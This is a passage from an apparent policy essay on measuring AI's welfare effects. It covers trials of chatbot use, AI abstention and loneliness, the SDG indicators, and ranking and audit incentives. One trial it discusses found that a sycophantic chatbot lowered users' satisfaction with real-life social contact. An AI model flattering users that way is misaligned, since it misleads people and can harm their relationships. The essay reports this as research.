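Often nobody controls who gets AI, so researchers have to compare adopters with similar people who haven't adopted it. They can test how well the groups match with data from earlier years. If adopters' life satisfaction was already rising faster before they started using AI, the groups were not comparable. This test requires survey data from before adoption, so it makes sense to start surveys now in places that AI has barely reached.

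### What the chatbot trials found

Most trials of chatbots and well-being compare one kind of chatbot with another. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, gave everyone ChatGPT and varied whether people typed or talked to it and what they discussed. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly the model's responses encouraged a relationship with the user. Ruan and colleagues cite the experiment on flattering chatbots by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*.

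These trials help a developer choose between designs, but they do not show whether people would be better off without a chatbot. Ruan and colleagues therefore called for trials in which some people abstain. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since reported one in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, in which they paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants.

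| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Main result for well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people | 4 weeks | Text or two kinds of voice; three kinds of topic | Loneliness fell slightly overall, but so did contact with other people |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | Five degrees of relationship-seeking; emotional or political topics | Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional or social health |
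| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | Satisfaction with real-life social contact was 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 US students | 6 weeks | Well-being app or waiting list | Loneliness fell faster with the app; no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress |
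| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | No AI for 14 days or for one day | Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group; no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being |

The trial by Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and they warn that holidays or the season could explain the changes over the four weeks. People who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier, but participants chose how long to chat, so this is only a correlation even though the trial was randomised.

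The interpretation of a result can also depend on the comparison group. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics with an AI for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. But compared with another 1,506 participants who talked to the AI only once, the people who discussed emotional topics were no worse off, and the people who discussed politics were better off. The difference between the two month-long groups may therefore reflect a benefit from discussing politics more than harm from discussing emotions. This interpretation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

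Ibrahim and colleagues included a group that didn't use AI, but its members answered only the first and last surveys, and the main comparisons are between chatbots. The gap in satisfaction could therefore mean that the sycophantic chatbot made people less happy with their friends, that the neutral one made them happier, or both. The conversations were also unusual because the researchers chose situations where flattery could do harm, such as a user who wants to end a friendship or is neglecting sleep.

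The trial by Zhao and colleagues is the most relevant to whether ordinary AI use benefits people. Its participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Those who stopped for two weeks, with software blocking 36 AI services in their browsers, saw more people in person and worked about as much as the others. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of a chatbot. They also became slightly less lonely, by enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The effect was still present two weeks after the trial, when they could use AI again.

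The result needs to be replicated. In the two-week group, 86% of people finished, compared with 74% in the one-day group. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, abstaining would look more beneficial than it was, although the researchers adjusted for drop-outs and got similar estimates. Participants also knew how long they had gone without ChatGPT, and those who gave it up for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly. Everyone had agreed to stop in exchange for $40 a week, so the trial left out the people who would find it hardest to do without AI.

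An AI app thus reduced loneliness in one trial, while giving up AI reduced it in another. Both results can be right, because the app encouraged students to do things with other people, such as paying someone a compliment, whereas ChatGPT probably saved many users from having to ask anyone for help. But two of the app study's authors work for the app's maker and a third owns shares in it, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

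Luna Carmeno and colleagues found slightly more studies with positive results for subjective well-being than with negative ones. They think this is likely because many of the studies tested tools designed to improve well-being. A measure for society that combines trial results should therefore weight them by how people use AI, rather than by how many trials each kind of product has had.

### Surveys and company announcements

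Much of the evidence in the news lacks a comparison that could isolate AI's effect. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries in 2026, and a third said they had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link.

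This caution is justified, because AI companions could look harmful even if they helped. Imagine 1,000 young people, of whom 300 are lonely. Half of the lonely ones try an AI companion, and so do 26% of the others, which makes 332 users. If the companions have no effect, 45% of users are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. If the companions cure one in five of their lonely users, the share of users who are lonely falls to 36%, but a survey would still find users lonelier than non-users.

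Layoffs are a different kind of weak evidence, because the companies themselves judge whether the jobs would still exist without AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, as Fortune reported in December 2026. But a company that hired too many people or lost customers may blame AI because it would rather tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Another may cut jobs because of AI and not say so, to avoid public anger.

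The count averages about 5,000 layoffs a month, compared with well over a million layoffs nationwide in an ordinary month. It leaves out jobs that companies never advertised because AI could do the work, and it includes people who soon found a better job, so the true job loss could be larger or smaller than 208,000. The figure is useful as a record of what companies say, and perhaps as an early warning about which occupations to study.

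### What trials miss

Comparing employment at firms that adopt AI with employment at similar firms that don't would be better, but it could still give the wrong answer for the whole economy. Suppose two firms have 100 workers each. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and grows to 110 workers, while its rival loses customers and shrinks to 80. The comparison suggests that AI created 30 jobs, but the two firms together have lost ten. Randomly choosing which firm gets AI would not fix this, because the other firm would still lose customers to it and so would not show what employment would have been without AI.

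Trials of individuals have the same weakness. When a participant in the trial by Zhao and colleagues phoned his mother for a recipe instead of asking ChatGPT, she gained a conversation too, but the researchers did not survey her. His friends could also keep using AI. If they had stopped as well, he might have found more people with time to talk, so the trial may understate how much AI has changed social life. It could also overstate the harm, because spending two weeks without a tool people have built routines around differs from never having had it.

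Slow effects are even harder to measure. None of the five well-being trials lasted longer than six weeks. A trainee lawyer who lets AI draft every contract may do better work this year but be a worse lawyer in ten years. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, for about a year, and links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. But the users chose their own habits, and only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. The study's statistical correction for this loss depends on assumptions about why people dropped out.

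Longer trials would help, but products change faster than trials can finish. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments in early 2026 with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. People who don't use AI are also becoming scarcer, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so researchers will increasingly have to ask users to stop instead of asking non-users to start.

National indicators can track users and non-users for decades, even as AI products change, but they can't identify causes and they miss some people. They are most useful for estimating how much of a national change a trial's result could explain. Suppose a national survey finds that loneliness has risen by 0.3 standard deviations in five years, and half of adults use AI much as the participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues did. If AI makes each user lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, it raises the national average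 by 0.05, or a sixth of the increase. The rest must come from other causes, from AI's effects on non-users, or from changes too slow for a two-week trial to detect. A government would need both the trial and the national figure to estimate how much of the increase AI explains, and might blame chatbots for all of it if it had only the national figure.

Governments could also build a comparison into their own programmes. A ministry that plans to put AI tutors in every school could choose at random which districts get them first, then use the national reading survey to compare districts. To capture effects on non-users within a district, the survey would have to include pupils who don't use the AI tutors, and perhaps private tutors who lose work because of them. The comparison would still miss effects that cross district borders, and it could last only as long as the ministry was willing to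 make the last districts wait.

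## Whether measurement changed what governments did

Every UN member state adopted the SDGs at once, so researchers cannot compare countries that adopted them with similar countries that did not. They have instead looked for signs of the goals' influence in what governments say, how they organise themselves, what they spend and what happens to people. They have found many such signs in policy documents and far fewer elsewhere.

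### Language, institutions and budgets

In the largest review of this evidence, published in 2022, a team of 61 scholars assessed more than 3,000 studies from 2016 to April 2021. They concluded that the SDGs had mainly changed how governments and international organisations talk about development. They found only isolated cases of new laws and reorganised ministries, and little evidence that governments had reallocated funding.

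Some of the institutional changes were real. The Netherlands set up coordinating bodies in its central agencies, and in several countries civil society groups used the goals to hold officials to their promises. But governments tended to pick goals that suited their existing policies. Paraguay adopted its development plan for 2030 a year before the SDGs and never merged the two. The review also cites South Africa's energy plan, which was adopted four years after the goals and still expected coal to supply 59% of the country's electricity in 2030. This example is less convincing, because coal's share was well over 80% at the time.

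Many of the studies in the review assumed that if a government moved closer to the SDGs after 2015, the SDGs were the reason. This assumption should exaggerate the goals' influence, which makes the review's conclusion that they had little more believable. However, the review relied mainly on work in English and had little data on local government, where some of the stronger effects seem to be. It would also have missed any law that took more than about five years to pass.

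Later findings are mostly similar. UNDP (2024) also found more SDG language in policy documents but little evidence of decisions based on the goals. CORDIS's *Global Governance through Goals?*, an EU summary of a research project that ran until 2024, reports "only limited steering effects". It also reports that many international organisations cite the goals to justify what they were already doing. The project shares several researchers with the 2022 review, so its findings are not independent confirmation.

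AidData, a research group at the American university William & Mary, found separately that donors' funding priorities barely changed from the six years before the SDGs to the six years after. It used machine learning to sort 2.7 million aid projects from 2010 to 2021 by SDG, including those that predated the goals.

| Goal | Share of SDG-related aid, 2010–2015 | Share, 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Health (3) | 14% | 16% |
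| Peace, justice and institutions (16) | 13% | 11% |
| Jobs and growth (8) | 10% | 12% |
| Gender equality (5) | 1% | 1.4% |
| Inequality (10) | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The share of aid that served none of the goals fell from 29% in 2015 to 20% soon afterwards, but rose back to 28% by 2021. The goals may have had a brief effect, or the pandemic may have changed what donors paid for. The trend for the poorest countries is harder to reconcile with a promise to leave no one behind. In 2010 low-income countries received $1.54 of SDG-related aid for every dollar that went to lower-middle-income countries, but by 2021 this had fallen to $1.05.

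Aid is only a small part of what governments spend. UNDP encourages governments to tag their own budgets, labelling each item of spending with the goals it serves. Tagging can show the public where money goes, but a government can't tell whether the SDGs changed its spending if it tags only this year's budget. It would also need to tag a budget from before 2015 in the same way, as AidData did with aid.

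### Data on sensitive subjects

The indicators have fared much like the goals. The IAEG-SDGs reports that many governments still underuse them in making policy, even where the data exist. Statistical offices and planning ministries often coordinate poorly, and in many countries SDG reporting is separate from the ordinary statistical system. Countries are more willing to pay for a statistic when it informs a decision they already have to make.

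According to the same review, the SDGs gave statisticians "legitimacy and political cover" to measure corruption, bribery and illicit financial flows. A statistician who proposes a survey on bribes may seem to be accusing her own government, but she can defend it as part of her job if the survey is for an indicator that every government has accepted.

This is a real achievement, though it means that countries have better data on bribery, not that officials take fewer bribes. It could matter for AI too. A researcher at an AI company who wants to know whether its chatbot makes people lonelier has to ask her managers to pay for a study that could embarrass them. She would have an easier time persuading them if every competitor had to answer the same question.

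### Fewer than one in five targets on track

According to the 2026 Sustainable Development Report, fewer than one in five SDG targets are on track worldwide (reported in Russell, 2026, *‘The World Knows What Must Be Done’*). The UN's figure of 36% is higher at least partly because it also counts targets with moderate progress.

A low share of targets on track does not by itself show that measurement failed, because the share depends on how ambitious the targets were. A target can be off track while life improves a great deal. Brookings' *How is the world doing on the SDGs?* (2024) reports that deaths of children under five fell from 6.1 million in 2015 to 4.9 million in 2022, yet 60 countries were on course to miss the child mortality target.

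A better test of the SDGs' influence is whether progress sped up after 2015. Brookings compared countries' rates of progress before and after that year and found that three indicators improved faster, eight kept the same pace and nine slowed down. This is discouraging but not conclusive, because progress often slows as the easiest gains run out. *The Sustainable Development Goals at 10*, published by The Loop, lists other explanations, including the pandemic, geopolitical tension and contradictions between the goals themselves. The pandemic can't be the only cause, because Brookings finds that many of the shortfalls were visible before 2020.

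The three indicators that sped up were new HIV infections, access to HIV treatment and access to electricity. HIV programmes had large dedicated funds and their own institutions long before the SDGs, which fits Brookings' view that arrangements for specific issues still matter. The indicators may have helped those institutions direct their money, but the trend can't show whether they did. *Change of pace*, an earlier paper on the Millennium Development Goals, also compared progress with previous trends and estimated how many extra lives any acceleration had saved. Even a clear acceleration would not isolate the effect of measurement, because the indicators came with goals, campaigns and aid.

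### How a published number can move a government

Other indicators have had clearer effects. Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report on human trafficking that sorts countries into tiers, and in 2004 it added a watch list. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons estimate that in any given year, countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to make trafficking a crime as countries outside it. Countries on the watch list or in the lowest tier tended to be more corrupt and less democratic, which should have made reform less likely, so the United States did not seem to be picking countries that were about to act anyway. But the evidence is observational, and it concerns whether countries passed laws, not how many people were trafficked.

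Kelley and Simmons describe several ways a rating can influence a government. Voters and campaigners can use it against their government, and officials may act to protect their reputations before the next edition. Investors and donors may also respond to it. For example, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, uses 17 indicators compiled by others and funds only countries that score above the median. Kelley and Simmons's *Introduction* (2019) to a set of studies on such indicators puts the most weight on repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their reputation.

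Doing Business, the World Bank ranking that staff altered for China and others, used nearly all of these. The Bank published the underlying data for several years before it began ranking countries. Within a year of the first public rankings, governments including Algeria, Malawi and Mali were asking how to improve their positions. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) examined 2016 news stories in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the index. In half of these countries, officials had publicly committed to a particular rank. Russia, for example, wanted to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. The paper also reports an experiment in which the ranking affected how professional investors judged investment opportunities.

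The SDG indicators resemble Doing Business before it ranked countries. The table compares the pressures behind the SDGs with those behind the two ratings.

| Source of pressure | Trafficking report and Doing Business | SDG indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with peers | Public tiers or ranks every year | No official ranking; SDSN publishes an unofficial one |
| Domestic pressure | A single verdict that newspapers can print | Some, where civil society groups use the goals |
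| Investors | Strong for Doing Business | Some "SDG" investment, but little sign of penalties for poor results |
| Conditions on money | US aid depends partly on both, though trafficking sanctions are rare | Almost none |

The SDGs also rarely make one person responsible for a result. Inequality, for example, depends on taxes, wages, schools and housing, so the ministers in charge of each can blame the others. A justice minister, by contrast, knows she will be blamed if her country is put on the trafficking watch list.

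SDSN surveyed its own experts and more than 1,000 other people in 2026 and found broad support for keeping the SDGs after 2030, with stronger financing and governance. The respondents probably favored the goals more than most people do, so their concern about how the goals are implemented is more informative than their support for keeping them.

### Decisions about AI that a welfare measure could inform

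As of late 2026, no major AI law or international agreement appears to attach consequences to a measure of how AI affects people's welfare. This fits the UN panel's finding that instruments for governing AI rarely measure their real-world effects. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does attach consequences to a different number. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. Regulators can check that number before release, but it doesn't measure a model's effects on people. The Act will also require some organisations to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's rights before they use it, but these assessments are the organisations' own forecasts.

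Public procurement is the easiest place to start because a government can set conditions on its own spending without a new law. A hospital network could buy an AI scheduling system on a one-year contract and renew it only if waiting times fall further than in hospitals that don't have the system yet. It would also need to track patients who drop off the waiting list, because the system could shorten waiting times by discouraging patients.

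Release decisions are harder, because nobody can measure how a product affects people's lives before they use it. A company could first offer a new chatbot to a random 2% of its users and compare them with the rest for three months. If the first group slept worse or saw their friends less, the company would hold back the full release. Monitoring should continue even after a good result, because some harms take years to appear.

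Welfare measures are well suited to triggering audits. If surveys suggest that teenagers who use a product are becoming more anxious, a regulator could demand the company's internal research and usage records. The surveys would not have to prove that the product was responsible, because a false alarm would take up some staff time, whereas a fine based on the same evidence could punish the company for something it didn't do.

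Liability requires much stronger evidence, and average effects fit it badly. Suppose 2 in 1,000 people would have a mental health crisis in a year without a product, and 3 in 1,000 have one with it. If the product prevents no crises, the chance that it caused a particular user's crisis, going by these figures alone, is

$$\frac{3 - 2}{3} \approx 33\%$$

Many courts ask whether the product more likely than not caused the harm, so this user would lose unless she had other evidence, such as her conversations with the chatbot. With a million users, the company would have caused 1,000 crises and could win every case. A regulator that charged companies for the estimated total harm would avoid this problem but would need a very good estimate.

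### How much should depend on the score

Stronger consequences give people more reason to improve a score by whatever means are easiest. More than 50 countries set up committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that these countries rose about 1.03 places for each reform, compared with 0.55 for countries without a committee. The committees may have chosen better reforms, or reforms that counted more towards the ranking. Another study, which Doshi and colleagues cite, compared the index with surveys of firms and found little relationship between a country's formal rules and how long firms waited for permits. A government could therefore adopt the reforms the World Bank hoped for and still do little for the businesses the ranking was supposed to help.

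Audits can deter outright cheating if the penalties keep up with the rewards. Let $B$ be what a false score earns, $p$ the chance that an auditor discovers it and $L$ the loss that follows. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$B < pL$$

If a false score would earn an AI supplier $2 million and auditors catch one cheat in ten, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter cheating. A city that can't impose such a penalty should check more often or make less of the contract depend on the score. This rule doesn't stop a supplier from neglecting whatever isn't measured.

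For that reason, it seems sensible to increase the consequences in steps. A new welfare measure could begin with publication by company and product, since Doing Business suggests that named comparisons can change what people do before any money is involved. A bad result could then lead to an audit. A government would let the measure decide part of a contract's price only after independent surveys had confirmed it for several years, including on outcomes that it doesn't reward. Regulators shouldn't have to wait for this to address serious, well-documented harms, because they can act on direct evidence without a welfare score.
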